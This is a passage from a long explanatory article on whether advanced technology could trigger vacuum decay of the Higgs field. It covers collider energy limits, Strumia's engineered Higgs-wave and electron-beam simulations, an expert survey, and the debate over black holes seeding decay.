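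That rules out rings for much higher energies. Casher and Nussinov, in *Is the Planck Momentum Attainable?*, require only that a particle not radiate away all its energy in one turn. To meet that condition at a collision energy of 10^10 GeV, a proton ring would have to be wider than the orbit of Jupiter. Even a ring with a radius of ten billion light years would fail it at roughly 10^14 GeV, a hundred-thousandth of the Planck energy.

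A straight accelerator avoids this loss, and its length is the beam energy divided by the energy gained per metre. At 0.1 GeV per metre, close to what existing technology can do, a beam of 10^9 GeV needs about 10 million km. The forum post *Destroying the universe* compares this with the distance to the Moon, and it is about 25 times as long. Casher and Nussinov put the limit for ordinary materials near 10 GeV per metre, because stronger fields tear electrons out of atoms. A plasma can withstand stronger fields because its electrons have already been stripped from their atoms. Avi Loeb's Scientific American article *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* suggests that laser-driven plasma accelerators could be 10,000 times shorter than present ones. Lacki's limit is higher still, at the point where the field starts to create electrons and positrons from empty space.

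The table gives the combined length of two accelerators that fire at each other.

| Accelerating field | Energy gained per metre | Length for 10^10 GeV | Length for the Planck energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to existing technology | 0.1 GeV | 100 million km | 13,000 light years |
| Limit for ordinary materials | 10 GeV | 1 million km | 130 light years |
| Plasma, on Loeb's estimate | 1,000 GeV | 10,000 km | 1.3 light years |
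| Limit for empty space | 1.3 × 10^9 GeV | 8 metres | 9 million km |

Even with the weakest of these fields, a collider that reached the instability scale would be two thirds as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Humanity could not build one now, but it would fit inside the solar system. A Planck-energy collider would fit only if its builders could sustain fields at the limit of what physics allows.

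### How much energy would it take?

Length is the smaller obstacle to reaching the Planck energy. When two protons meet, they usually break up without any of their constituents hitting each other squarely, and only the square hits show what happens at the full energy. The target area for such a hit shrinks as 1/E^2, while protons present about the same area to each other as before. Lacki estimates that at the Planck energy only one proton collision in 10^41 would be informative. The others would waste their energy, so that a single informative event would cost at least

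10^56 × (E / Planck energy)^3 erg

At the Planck energy itself, this is 10^49 joules, or the mass of about 70 Suns converted entirely into energy. Spending that much over a million years would take the output of about a billion Suns. Electron beams would need almost as much energy. Loeb imagines a civilization that collides electrons at the Planck energy within its own planetary system, but he considers only the accelerator's length.

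At 10^10 GeV, the formula gives about 5 × 10^21 joules. Humanity uses that much energy in nine years, and the Sun emits it in 14 millionths of a second. A real machine would need far more, because much of its energy would be wasted. Danchev and colleagues note that the LHC consumes about 17,000 times the power its beams radiate. At that ratio, one event would still take only a quarter of a second of the Sun's output.

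Neutrinos rarely interact with each other, so beams of them would waste much less energy. Lacki's minimum for one Planck-energy event between two neutrinos is about 4 × 10^45 erg, or 33,000 years of the Sun's output, which a Type II civilization could supply over time. But neutrinos have no electric charge, so electric fields can't accelerate them. The builders would have to accelerate charged particles to at least the same energy and let them decay into neutrinos, so they would still face every other difficulty of a Planck accelerator.

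Gravity is one of these difficulties. The electric or magnetic field in an accelerator contains energy, and enough energy in a given region collapses into a black hole. Casher and Nussinov show that if the field fills a roughly spherical region, a field able to bring a proton to the Planck energy always contains enough energy to collapse, even if the region is made larger and the field weaker. Lacki puts the limit at about 10^18 GeV per particle. At 10^10 GeV the field would contain only about 10^−16 of the energy needed for a collapse, so the problem doesn't arise.

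Lacki suggests that a field confined to a thin tube might get around the limit, although it could be unstable. Casher and Nussinov reject the straight tube because, by their calculation, it would weigh as much as 20,000 Suns and the particle would have to keep to its path to within a tenth of an atom's width. Nobody could correct the particle's course, because a signal sent at the speed of light would barely overtake it. They conclude that the Planck energy is unattainable in principle. Lacki disagrees because some exploding stars throw out matter so close to the speed of light that a particle with much less energy within the flow could have the Planck energy as seen from outside. No known law forbids that, so "unattainable in principle" is probably too strong, though the practical conclusion is much the same for a civilization confined to one solar system.

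### Experiments without a natural counterpart

A collider of 10^10 GeV would operate at energies that natural collisions have probably reached, but it could produce more collisions than nature has. If ten billion collisions have passed without disaster, the chance of disaster in each is probably below about one in ten billion, but it might not be zero. By Lacki's estimate of the energy required, a civilization that devoted the Sun's whole output to such a collider could match the number of natural collisions in open space in about two days. If Strumia's crowded sources raised the natural total by a factor of 10^20, however, the collider could not match it before the Sun burned out.

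Cosmic rays collide in pairs, or at most in threes, and so do particles in ordinary colliders. Collider beams are about a micrometre wide, vastly wider than the distance within which particles of 10^10 GeV would have to meet. Strumia's estimate implies that each additional beam of that width would make a simultaneous collision rarer by a factor of about 10^39. A civilization that simply built a bigger collider would therefore not bring 1,000 particles together by accident. It would have to focus and time its beams for that purpose, and the cosmic-ray record provides no test of such a collision. *Destroying the universe* likewise concludes that cosmic rays show that collision energy near the instability scale is not enough on its own to start vacuum decay, but place no constraint on engineered collisions of many particles.

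The particles might also have to be coherent, with their waves rising and falling in step like those of photons in a laser beam. Many coherent particles act as a single strong wave, while the same number out of step mostly produce heat. Nothing keeps cosmic rays from separate places in step. No natural event resembles a coherent wave of Higgs bosons, so we can only use theory to judge whether one could start vacuum decay.

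The hot early universe brought huge numbers of particles together, though in random arrangements. Physicists generally assume that it passed through temperatures far above anything an accelerator has produced. *Destroying the universe* points out that the firm evidence comes from the formation of the first nuclei and reaches only a few thousandths of a GeV. A safety argument based on higher temperatures in the early universe therefore depends on the theory of what happened before those nuclei formed.

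Extreme cold has no natural counterpart either. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps most of space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and the Boomerang Nebula, the coldest natural place astronomers have found, is at about one degree. Laboratories have cooled small clouds of atoms to less than a billionth of a degree. No known theory connects cold with vacuum decay, and cooling removes the energy that a critical bubble would need. The case for these experiments' safety rests on that reasoning alone, because no matter in our past light cone had been so cold before, unless someone elsewhere has done the same.

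## Could a collision or an engineered field start vacuum decay?

A bubble of lower Higgs vacuum could start growing with little energy. Strumia puts the minimum at about 500 joules, which a one-kilogram weight gains in a fall of 51 metres. The cosmic ray of 1991 alone carried a tenth of that. A Higgs boson is a quantum of the Higgs field, the smallest unit in which the field can take up energy. The bubble is hard to produce because about a thousand of these quanta have to overlap within roughly 3 × 10^−25 metres, billions of times less than the width of a proton, and act as a single wave.

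### Why it takes a thousand quanta

Suppose something raises the Higgs field to a value h throughout a ball of radius r. The field has to drop back to almost zero over a distance of about r, and this slope costs energy. In the units particle physicists use, where ħ and c both equal one, the cost is roughly 4π r h^2. If h lies beyond the instability scale, the self-coupling λ is negative and the potential gives back roughly 4π|λ| r^3 h^4. The gain exceeds the cost when

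r h > 1/sqrt(|λ|)

A ball that meets this condition grows, and any other dissolves. The cheapest one that grows has a field just above the instability scale, h_s, and a radius of 1/(h_s sqrt(|λ|)). Its energy is

E ≈ 4π h_s / sqrt(|λ|)

A wave squeezed into a ball of radius r consists of quanta with an energy of about 1/r each, so their number is

N ≈ E r ≈ 4π/|λ|

With |λ| near 0.01, N is about 1,000. Strumia confirmed these estimates by solving the field equation numerically. The least energetic critical bubble has an energy of about 3 × 10^12 GeV, or 500 joules. In the simulation, such a bubble dissolved into about 2,300 quanta. Some other shapes need only about 1,000, but giving each quantum more energy does not reduce the number further.

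The formula for N, the number of quanta, doesn't depend on the instability scale. If the true scale were 5 × 10^11 GeV instead of 10^10 GeV, a critical bubble would need about 25,000 joules, still a trivial amount of energy, but N would hardly change.

### Why two particles are not enough

Two particles could in principle collide with a combined energy of 3 × 10^12 GeV. Cosmic rays in open space have probably never collided at quite that energy, so the argument that such collisions are safe relies mainly on theory.

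The laws of particle physics are almost the same in both directions of time. When a critical bubble dissolves, it turns into a couple of thousand Higgs bosons flying outward, and practically never into two enormously energetic particles. The reverse, in which two such particles meet and form a critical bubble, must therefore be about as rare.

The number of quanta in a coherent wave varies around an average N, and the probability of finding none is e^(−N). Space containing only two particles is nearly empty, so the probability that it will turn into the wave is roughly the same. For N = 1,000, this is 10^−434. The estimate ignores the forces between the quanta, but more careful calculations also give an exponentially small probability.

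In the early 1990s, Mikhail Voloshin worked out the case of a thin-walled bubble. The collision's energy must first form a bubble, which may be smaller than the critical size, and the bubble must then tunnel through the rest of the barrier. More energy makes the tunnelling easier, and no tunnelling is needed if the energy equals the barrier's height. But more energy also makes the bubble harder to form, because a larger bubble contains more quanta. Voloshin found that the exponent never falls below 16% of its value for spontaneous decay, and Strumia repeated the calculation with the same result.

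If the exponent for spontaneous decay is 1,000, a round figure for the Higgs field, a collision at the best possible energy would start decay with a probability of e^(−160), or 3 × 10^−70. At 500 joules per attempt, a civilization would need to use more energy than all the ordinary matter in the observable universe contains to expect one success.

The thin-wall case probably overstates the danger, because a Higgs bubble has a thick wall. Kuznetsov and Tinyakov studied thick walls in 1997 and found that almost all of the suppression remains, at least up to energies near the top of the barrier. Their potential differs from the Higgs potential, but Strumia made a simpler calculation for the Higgs case and found that the collision's gain in tunnelling is cancelled by a loss in forming the bubble. This calculation fixes the bubble's shape in advance, and Strumia concedes that it cannot capture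 the full problem. A separate argument supports the same conclusion. Spontaneous decay proceeds mainly through bubbles whose field is far stronger than the instability scale, because λ is more negative there. A collision near 10^10 GeV can assist only bubbles with much weaker fields, which are far less likely to form spontaneously.

One possible loophole, called "Higgsplosion", was that the number of ways a collision can produce N Higgs bosons grows as N factorial. In the usual approximation, this makes such events common once N reaches about 4π/λ, the number needed for a critical bubble. But the approximation stops working at that point, and Strumia cites a calculation by another method in which the probability stays exponentially small.

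Some of this protection should extend to lower vacua that nobody has thought of. For a field whose potential has the same simple shape, the exponent B for spontaneous decay and the number of quanta N are both proportional to 1/|λ|. A vacuum that has lasted 13.8 billion years must have a B of at least about 400, which implies a critical bubble of nearly 200 quanta. The chance per collision would then be around 10^−83. If the bubble had a thin wall, Voloshin's reduction could leave an exponent of 64, raising the chance to 10^−28. A civilization that ran many powerful colliders for long enough might make 10^28 collisions.

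These estimates do not cover collisions violent enough to make a tiny black hole. Cuspinera, Gregory and colleagues (2018) argue in *Higgs Vacuum Decay from Particle Collisions?* that such a black hole could seed vacuum decay.

### Why heat does not help

An experimenter might instead collide so many particles at once that they form a fireball hotter than the instability scale. But heat raises the barrier. Most particles get heavier as the Higgs field grows, so in a hot, crowded region every particle adds to the cost of raising the field. Strumia uses a formula in which this acts like an extra mass for the Higgs field, proportional to the temperature T. The barrier then has a height of about 6.6 T/|λ|. The chance that a random fluctuation will cross a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/T), and the temperature cancels out:

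e^(−6.6/|λ|)

For |λ| = 0.01, this is about 10^−287. Doubling a fireball's temperature doubles both the available energy and the height of the barrier, so a metastable vacuum could have survived a very hot early universe.

Dense matter has a similar effect. *Destroying the universe* concludes that a static lump of it would stabilize the vacuum, because all the matter in the lump would have to become heavier for the decay to start.

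### A wave of Higgs bosons aimed at a point

To avoid both problems, the experimenter has to supply the Higgs quanta in the right arrangement from the start. Strumia simulated a thin spherical shell of Higgs waves that converges on a point and gets stronger as it shrinks. With about 1,000 quanta of around 10^10 GeV each, there is a sharp threshold above which the resulting bubble grows. Just below it, the field at the centre still goes far past the instability scale, but the bubble dissolves into an outgoing wave. A wave of about 2,500 less energetic quanta also works, with roughly half the total energy. Neither case requires tunnelling, so the exponential suppression disappears.

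Nobody knows how to make such a wave. Higgs bosons have no electric charge, so an accelerator can't steer them, and they decay almost at once. Even at an energy of 10^9 GeV, with its lifetime stretched by relativity, a Higgs boson travels only 0.37 micrometres on average. Strumia imagines surrounding the target with colliders for muons, which are heavier relatives of the electron. When a muon and an antimuon meet at a slight angle with exactly the right energies, they can merge into a single Higgs boson that keeps moving in the direction of the beams.

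The exclusion principle limits the density of muons or electrons because no two identical ones can occupy the same state. Even at that limit, only about one encounter in a hundred million would yield a Higgs boson, so producing a thousand Higgs bosons would take around 10^11 encounters. Existing colliders reach densities about 10^15 times lower than the limit. Photons do not obey the exclusion principle and can also merge into Higgs bosons, but lasers produce photons of a few electronvolts, far below the 10^9 GeV needed.

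Even with better beams, muon collisions would not produce the right kind of wave, according to *Destroying the universe*. Each collision creates a Higgs boson in a particular place with a particular momentum, whereas in the simulated wave every boson is spread over the whole shell and all of them are in step. A thousand separate bosons arriving together would not form this wave, and the failed muon collisions would fill the centre with hot debris. To produce the right wave, the muons would have to start out spread over the shell, with the position of each linked to that of its partner. *Destroying the universe* describes even one such pair as completely out of reach, and starting vacuum decay would take a vast number of them at the same moment.

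### The electron beams of 2026

On 12 October 2026, Strumia revised the paper and added a scheme that would avoid this objection, because the Higgs quanta would synchronize on their own. In the September 2023 version, Strumia had dismissed beams of protons or electrons, arguing that heat from their collisions would dominate. The revision says only that heat might dominate, and proposes a kind of beam that should produce less of it. Strumia acknowledges help from two AI systems, Claude and ChatGPT, with the new work.

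The beams consist of right-handed electrons, whose spin points along their direction of motion. The weak force does not act on these electrons, but they carry hypercharge, a quantity related to electric charge that the Higgs field also carries. Four or more beams pass through one point. While they keep flowing, that point contains a dense concentration of hypercharge, with a field around it like the electric field around an atomic nucleus.

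If that field is strong enough, it creates pairs of Higgs quanta with opposite hypercharge out of empty space, drives one member of each pair away and traps the other at the centre. Each trapped quantum makes it more likely that others will join it in the same state, as with photons in a laser, so their number grows exponentially. The growth starts from a quantum fluctuation that counts as half a quantum, and the number has to double between 11 and 12 times to reach the 1,500 or so that a growing bubble needs.

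Two side effects work against this. The field also creates quarks and other particles that partly cancel the hypercharge, and the top quarks among them increase the energy needed to raise the Higgs field. But the exclusion principle limits how many of these particles can fit in the centre, and Strumia finds that the Higgs field keeps growing despite them.

The outcome in the simulation depends on the strength of the source, Z. At Z = 90, the Higgs field grows, levels off and then oscillates without causing decay. At Z = 100, the field first levels off at about twice the instability scale, but after about 10^−30 seconds a bubble forms and expands at nearly the speed of light.

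The run at Z = 100 uses about 20 million electrons, each with an energy of 5 × 10^10 GeV. Their total energy is about 160 million joules, as much as in five litres of petrol, and the electrons carry most of it away again. If they gained 0.1 GeV per metre, each accelerator would be 500 million km long, more than three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The plasma accelerators that Loeb envisages would be 50,000 km long. A civilization spread through its solar system could perhaps build either. Focusing the beams is much harder, because they would have to converge on a core about 3 × 10^−25 metres in radius, roughly 10^18 times narrower than the beams of present colliders, and be about as dense there as the exclusion principle allows.

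Strumia lists many approximations in the calculation, which treats the beams as perfectly spherical and nearly steady. It treats the quarks and other particles that the field creates as massless and cold, and assumes they adjust instantly. It leaves out scattering, heating and the possible build-up of other fields related to the weak force. Strumia also chose the size of the source to favour decay. A change of about 10% in Z reverses the outcome, so any of these choices could matter. Strumia concludes that only a full computation can show whether an optimized version would work.

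Neglecting heating looks especially risky. Strumia estimates that a few per cent of the electrons would scatter as they passed through. About 16,000 electrons arrive in the time light takes to cross the core's radius, so several hundred would scatter in that time. Their combined energy would exceed that of a critical bubble. Much of the debris would fly straight out, but what stayed behind might raise the barrier enough to prevent decay.

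Nobody would produce the inward Higgs wave by accident. The electron scheme is slightly less exotic, because builders of any collider at these energies would want very dense beams to make collisions frequent. But particle physicists normally use two beams, and often collide particles with their antiparticles, whose hypercharges cancel. Several polarized beams of the same charge, all flowing continuously through one tiny point, would be a strange design for anyone not trying to build up the Higgs field.

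### Could anyone control the bubble?

Strumia also speculates that someone might start vacuum decay on purpose to extract energy from the vacuum. Most particles become extremely heavy inside the bubble, so particles that hit its wall from outside push the wall inward. In principle, intense beams or a hot enough gas on all sides could hold the bubble in place. The pressure required depends on the energy difference between the two vacua, which nobody knows. If the lower vacuum is as deep as the Planck scale, controlling the bubble is hopeless.

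If the lower vacuum instead lies close to the instability scale, the bubble could release about 10^28 joules, as much as the Sun emits in 26 seconds, before its own gravity became important. At that point the bubble would be about 10^−16 metres in radius and less than 10^−24 seconds old. Holding it back for longer without letting gravity take over would take more energy than it had released, and closing it would take at least as much. Strumia sees a possible net gain only if part of the interior collapses into a black hole, which would remain after the experimenters closed the bubble. A black hole of 10^11 kilograms would radiate about 10^11 watts, as much as a hundred large power stations produce.

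In the 2026 revision, Strumia adds that control "is not established and involves dangerously fast time-scales". No signal could cross the bubble in time for anyone to notice and correct a weak spot in the pressure. The experimenters would have to get the pressure right everywhere in advance and could not learn from a failed attempt.

### What physicists expect

In 2025, Jordan Stone and three colleagues published what they believe is the first structured survey of experts on these questions, *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*. They asked 105 researchers and received 20 replies, 17 of them from people who had published on vacuum decay. On average, respondents put the probability that our vacuum is metastable at 45.6%. Seven answered 10% or less, six answered 50%, and seven answered between 70% and 95%.

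The survey also asked how likely it is, if our vacuum is metastable, that arbitrarily advanced technology could "reliably" induce decay, whether on purpose or by accident. The reported mean is 18.8%, and 11 respondents answered zero. But this mean doesn't match the replies that Stone and colleagues describe. Five were between 90% and 100%, one was 50% and one was 10%. Even if all five of the high answers were 90% and everyone else answered zero, the mean would be

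(5 × 90 + 50 + 10) / 20 = 25.5%

The paper's standard deviation of 42 percentage points supports the same conclusion. Twenty answers between 0% and 100% with a mean of 18.8% cannot have a standard deviation above about 40, whereas 42 is consistent with a mean of about 27%. *Vacuum Decay*, a version of the survey report on the forum LessWrong, gives the same 18.8% and breakdown. It also reports a mean of 36.3% among respondents who had published on vacuum decay and rated their grasp of the question highly.

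Most answers were near one end of the scale or the other, so the average describes almost nobody's opinion. The respondents may not be typical either. Some physicists declined to take part because they feared that the media would use the results to attack present-day colliders, and Stone and colleagues suspect that the same fear led some who did take part to give lower answers. The word "reliably" may have lowered the answers further, even though a single accident would be enough.

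Four of the 11 who answered zero argued that if anything could induce vacuum decay, it would have happened already, either in the hot early universe or in some natural event since then. This is a good argument about ordinary colliders, but it is weak for engineered fields. Because heat raises the barrier to decay, even an extremely hot early universe would have tested only random motion, and no known natural process brings a thousand Higgs quanta into phase. Three others thought that the energy was too high or that quantum field theory did not allow decay. The calculations for two-particle collisions support them, but the simulated inward wave shows that the theory does not forbid decay in general. Two said that experiments act only locally, but a bubble only has to start in one place.

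The five who answered 90% or more took the question's words "arbitrarily advanced" literally, reasoning that a civilization with such technology could do anything the laws of physics permit. Those laws also permit a broken glass to reassemble if someone starts every piece and every nearby air molecule with precisely the right motion. The inward Higgs wave, which is a dissolving bubble in reverse, may be out of reach because it would need similar precision. The electron-beam scheme, which came a year later, bears directly on their disagreement with the sceptics because it would not require anyone to prepare the Higgs quanta one by one, though it would need extraordinary beams.

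### An estimate of 25%

*Destroying the universe* estimates about a 25% chance that a galactic civilization could deliberately start vacuum decay. For the Higgs field, it multiplies a 90% chance that the true constants imply metastability if the Standard Model holds by an 80% chance that no unknown high-energy physics stabilizes the vacuum, and rounds the result to 70%. The post then considers two ways of triggering decay and adds a separate estimate for lower-energy vacua that a theory of quantum gravity might contain.

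| Route | Chance that our vacuum is metastable in this way | Chance that decay can be triggered, if so | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs field, coherent wave | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Higgs field, tiny black holes | 70% | 6% | 4% |
| Quantum gravity | 80% | 20% | 16% |

The 6% for black holes is a 20% chance that they can seed decay multiplied by a 30% chance that a civilization could make suitable ones. If the three routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 25%.

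Multiplying the survey's averages gives a lower figure, about 12%, using the corrected mean of 27% for the second question. Much of the difference comes from the first step, because the post's author is about 90% confident that our vacuum is metastable in one way or another, while the experts averaged 45.6%.

The post was online by 24 July 2026, before Strumia published the electron-beam scheme, and it covers only one method of making a coherent wave in detail, which uses muons. Its estimate for this route is 10% because preparing the wave seemed impossible, so the new scheme is a reason to raise that number, though perhaps not by much until someone has accounted for the heating. The scheme relies on Standard Model physics throughout, and a better calculation could test it without anyone having to build an accelerator. The 16% for quantum gravity, more than half of the total, is an admitted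 guess, and theorists do not yet know what to calculate to improve it.

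## Could tiny black holes start vacuum decay?

Standard calculations of vacuum decay assume perfectly smooth, empty space. An impurity could make decay start sooner, just as water usually starts to boil at a speck of dust or a scratch in the pan. In *Vacuum metastability with black holes*, Burda, Gregory and Moss (2015) added the simplest impurity that gravity allows, a tiny black hole, and concluded that it could trigger decay almost at once in a vacuum that would otherwise far outlast the present age of the universe.

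### How a hole could pay for a bubble

Stephen Hawking showed in 1974 that black holes radiate like hot bodies. In units of energy, the temperature of a hole of mass M is

T = ħc^3 / (8πGM)

so lighter holes are hotter. A hole with the mass of the Sun would be far colder than the space around it. A hole of ten grams would have a temperature of 10^12 GeV, a hundred times the instability scale, and a radius of 1.5 × 10^−29 metres.

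Hawking radiation carries away a black hole's mass. *The fate of the Higgs vacuum* (Burda, Gregory and Moss, 2016) puts the fraction lost per unit of time at 3.6 × 10^−4/(G^2 M^3) for a hole of mass M, in units where ħ and c equal one. The loss speeds up as the hole shrinks, and a ten-gram hole would evaporate in about 5 × 10^−24 seconds. The real lifetime would be shorter, because this rate leaves out some known particles.

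In the proposal, a bubble of lower vacuum forms around the hole, and the hole supplies the energy from its own mass. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, so the hole loses entropy when it shrinks. The probability of such an event falls exponentially with the entropy lost, which gives an exponent of

B = (M_before^2 − M_after^2) / (2 M_p^2) ≈ E/T

Here M_p is the reduced Planck mass, 4.3 micrograms, and E is the energy of the bubble. The lowest-energy critical bubble of the Higgs field has an energy of about 3 × 10^12 GeV. Around a ten-gram black hole, B is therefore about 3, compared with about 1,900 for spontaneous decay in empty space.

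The hole must trigger decay before it evaporates. Burda and colleagues estimate the ratio of the two rates as

decay rate / evaporation rate ≈ 44 (M/M_p)^2 sqrt(B) e^(−B)

For ten grams and B = 3, decay is about 2 × 10^13 times as fast as evaporation.

The 2015 calculation covered only bubbles with thin walls, which the Higgs potential does not produce without a large correction. In 2016, Burda and colleagues solved the equations numerically for thick walls. Decay still outpaced evaporation for holes between 10^5 and 10^9 reduced Planck masses, or roughly 0.4 grams to 4 kilograms. The exact range depends on the mass of the top quark.

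### What surrounds the hole?

Coleman's method for calculating tunnelling replaces ordinary time with imaginary time. Around a black hole, imaginary time repeats with a period of ħ/T, just as it does in the mathematical description of a heat bath at temperature T. The calculation by Burda and colleagues therefore describes a hole in the Hartle–Hawking state, in which the hole is in balance with equally hot radiation that fills all of space. A real small hole is closer to the Unruh state, in which it radiates into much colder surroundings and gets almost nothing back.

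The distinction matters because a critical bubble is about 20,000 times as wide as a ten-gram hole. In the Hartle–Hawking state, radiation at 10^12 GeV fills the region where the bubble has to form, but around a real hole, the radiation's density falls with the square of the distance from the hole.

Shkerin and Sibiryakov (2021), in *Black hole induced false vacuum decay from first principles*, developed a method for calculating the decay rate in either state and applied it to a simplified model with one dimension of space. In that model, a hot enough hole removed the exponential suppression even without a heat bath. They suspected that the simplification was responsible, since radiation cannot thin out in one dimension. Their second paper, *Black hole induced false vacuum decay* (2021), added a feature of real black holes, a barrier near the horizon that reflects part of the outgoing radiation.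 With this barrier, the suppression survived at every temperature for a hole in empty space. They expect the same in three dimensions, because the radiation would be so dilute at the distance that matters that each relevant wave would contain less than one particle on average, far too few to form a critical bubble.

Strumia (2022), in *Black holes don't source fast Higgs vacuum decay*, argues that even a heat bath would not make decay fast. Heat raises the barrier energy E in proportion to the temperature T, as in a fireball, so E/T never becomes small. Burda and colleagues divided by the hole's high temperature but ignored the same heat's effect on the Higgs potential. Strumia also argues more generally that the exponent can hardly depend on the hole's size, because the Higgs potential has almost the same shape at all large field values. The exponent must therefore be some number divided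 by the Higgs self-coupling, |λ|, and for a heat bath it comes to about 600. By Strumia's estimate, a single hole is safe if the exponent is above about 50, and at 600 it would take more than 10^200 holes to cause one decay.

The exponent is much less certain for a hole in empty space. Strumia offers two rough formulas for it, κ^2/|λ| and (4πκ)^4/(12|λ|), where κ is about 0.35 and measures how strongly heat affects the Higgs field. With |λ| at 0.01, they give 12 and about 3,000. An exponent of 12 would be too small to be safe, but the first formula leaves out numerical factors that could easily raise it above 50. Strumia's argument makes the proposal doubtful, but the exponent still had to be calculated.

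Geller and Telem (2026), in *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay*, accept more of the original idea. They let the hole emit whole bubbles as part of its Hawking radiation, and a very hot hole can emit some with enough energy to cross the barrier without tunnelling. But their simulations show that such a fast-moving wall quickly sheds energy as waves in the surrounding field. What remains is at most

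E_max ≈ 4πσ r_s^3 / δ

where r_s is the radius of the hole, σ the wall's energy per unit area and δ its thickness. Smaller holes are hotter, but their bubbles keep far less of their energy, so below a certain size the hole makes almost no difference. In the best case, the exponent falls to a fraction of its value for spontaneous decay:

(128/81) × (4δ/R_0)^(1/3)

Here R_0 is the radius at which a spontaneous bubble appears. If the wall is a thousandth as thick as R_0, the exponent falls to a quarter of its original value. A thinner wall makes this fraction smaller but raises the original exponent by more.

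Rossi (2025), in *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse*, follows the field from before the hole exists through the collapse. Rossi finds that a hole raises the decay rate only slightly, and most at an intermediate mass. For the smallest holes, the rate returns to its value in empty space, whereas Burda and colleagues found these holes the most dangerous. Geller and Telem thank Rossi for work on an earlier version of their project, so their result and Rossi's are not entirely independent. Both assume thin walls. *False vacuum decay around black holes* (2026) reports a numerical calculation in three dimensions of space, which the 2021 papers lacked. Decay remained exponentially suppressed for every mass of hole, and the same is most likely true for the Higgs field, according to the paper.

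Gregory (2023), in *Primordial Black Holes and Higgs Vacuum Decay*, defends the proposal. Gregory concedes that a real black hole is not in equilibrium with its surroundings, but notes that the imaginary-time method also gives the correct Hawking temperature, and argues that anyone who rejects the method for vacuum decay should reject it for the temperature too. Gregory adds that impurities speed up similar transitions throughout nature. But a black hole has the same temperature with or without a heat bath, so getting the temperature right does not show that the method gets the radiation far from the hole right. And an impurity can speed up decay a little without making it fast, as Geller, Telem and Rossi find.

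The critics are probably right about the Higgs field. The three-dimensional calculation of August 2026 is a reason to lower the 20% chance that *Destroying the universe* gave to seeding by black holes. Other fields could behave differently. Strumia notes that in some theories heat lowers the barrier instead of raising it, so a hot black hole would cause rapid decay. An evaporating black hole might also trigger decay into deeper vacua behind barriers near the Planck scale, because its temperature approaches that scale in the last stage of evaporation.

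### One flash would settle it

Stars leave behind black holes heavier than the Sun, which will take an extremely long time to evaporate. Much lighter ones could have formed from dense patches shortly after the Big Bang. Such a primordial black hole would be finishing its evaporation now if it began with about 4.5 × 10^11 kilograms, roughly the mass of a small mountain. As it shrank, it would pass through the dangerous range of 4 kilograms to 0.4 grams. Gregory infers that if our vacuum is metastable and the proposal is correct, no black hole lighter than that starting mass can have formed in our past light cone.

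A single confirmed case of a hole evaporating completely would therefore refute the proposal, unless our vacuum is stable. One second before the end, the hole would still weigh around a million kilograms, so the bright radiation from its last second would reach us before any bubble. Observers who were still alive after the flash ended would know that no bubble was coming.

Nobody has confirmed such a flash. In 2023, observations with the H.E.S.S. gamma-ray telescopes in Namibia set an upper limit of about 2,000 nearby explosions per cubic parsec per year, and the LHAASO observatory in China has since lowered that limit roughly tenfold. There could still be about one explosion a year within a third of a light year of us. Some physicists have suggested that an exploding primordial hole produced the neutrino of about 2 × 10^8 GeV that the KM3NeT detector in the Mediterranean recorded in February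 2023, but more ordinary sources could explain it. The lack of observed explosions is poor evidence that tiny black holes start vacuum decay, because there may simply be no primordial holes of the right mass. Rossi points out that if the critics are right, physicists can no longer use the survival of our vacuum to rule these holes out.

### Could a civilization make one?

The energy to make a ten-gram black hole would be easy to supply. Ten grams of mass is equivalent to 9 × 10^14 joules, which humanity uses in less than a minute. The difficulty is fitting that energy into a small enough space. According to the hoop conjecture, which Kip Thorne proposed in 1972, a mass M becomes a black hole once a hoop of circumference 4πGM/c^2 can pass around it in every direction. For ten grams, that circumference is 10^−28 metres.

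Two colliding particles would need about 460,000 times the Planck energy to make a ten-gram hole, and a civilization confined to one solar system probably couldn't reach even the Planck energy. A collision at the Planck energy might produce a hole of about 20 micrograms, which is too small for any of these calculations because they treat the hole as a classical object and only the fields around it as quantum.

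In some theories, extra dimensions of space make gravity strong at much lower energies, so ordinary colliders could produce tiny black holes. Burda and colleagues note that cosmic rays would then have produced them too, and our vacuum has survived. This is reassuring only for collisions at energies that cosmic rays have reached.

The alternative is to bring many particles together at once. A particle fits inside the hole only if its quantum wavelength is no longer than the hole's radius, so a ten-gram hole needs particles with energies of about 10^13 GeV. About 4 × 10^11 of them would have to meet within 10^−29 metres. A one-kilogram hole would need particles of only 10^11 GeV, but 10,000 times as many. The particles would not have to move in step, as the quanta in Strumia's simulated Higgs wave do, but that wave needs only about 1,000 quanta of 10^10 GeV, focused 20,000 times less tightly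 than the particles for a ten-gram hole. A civilization able to focus matter tightly enough to make the hole might find it easier to start vacuum decay without one.

Making a black hole might also be riskier than the finished hole. Shkerin and Sibiryakov say their method does not cover a hole's formation or final disappearance, either of which might further speed up decay. Rossi's calculation includes formation, but only as a smooth, spherical collapse.

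Light seems a good material for making a black hole because photons neither repel each other nor obey the exclusion principle. *No black holes from light*, a 2024 paper by Álvarez-Domínguez, Garay and colleagues, argues that nobody could make a kugelblitz, a black hole formed from light, with a radius between 10^−29 and 10^8 metres. Long before the light was dense enough to collapse, its electric field would turn much of it into electrons and positrons, which would carry the energy away. The result does not rule out primordial black holes that formed from radiation, because radiation in the early universe was equally dense on every side, so other particles would have come in as these escaped. It does seem to rule out making a black hole by focusing lasers on a point in empty space.

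### Why anyone would want one

Small black holes could convert any kind of matter into energy. *Are Black Hole Starships Possible?* (Crane and Westmoreland, 2009) considers a hole of about 600,000 tonnes as a spacecraft engine. It would be smaller than a proton, radiate 160 million billion watts and last three and a half years. The paper proposes making the hole with converging gamma-ray lasers, but *No black holes from light* argues against this method, so the builders would need another one.

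An engine like this would be far too heavy to trigger vacuum decay in Burda and colleagues' calculation, but only as long as it was kept fed. To keep its mass constant, the crew would have to add nearly two kilograms of matter a second through an opening narrower than a proton. If the supply stopped, the hole would shrink into the dangerous range within a few years. With many such engines in use, safety would depend on every owner keeping theirs fed for as long as the holes existed.

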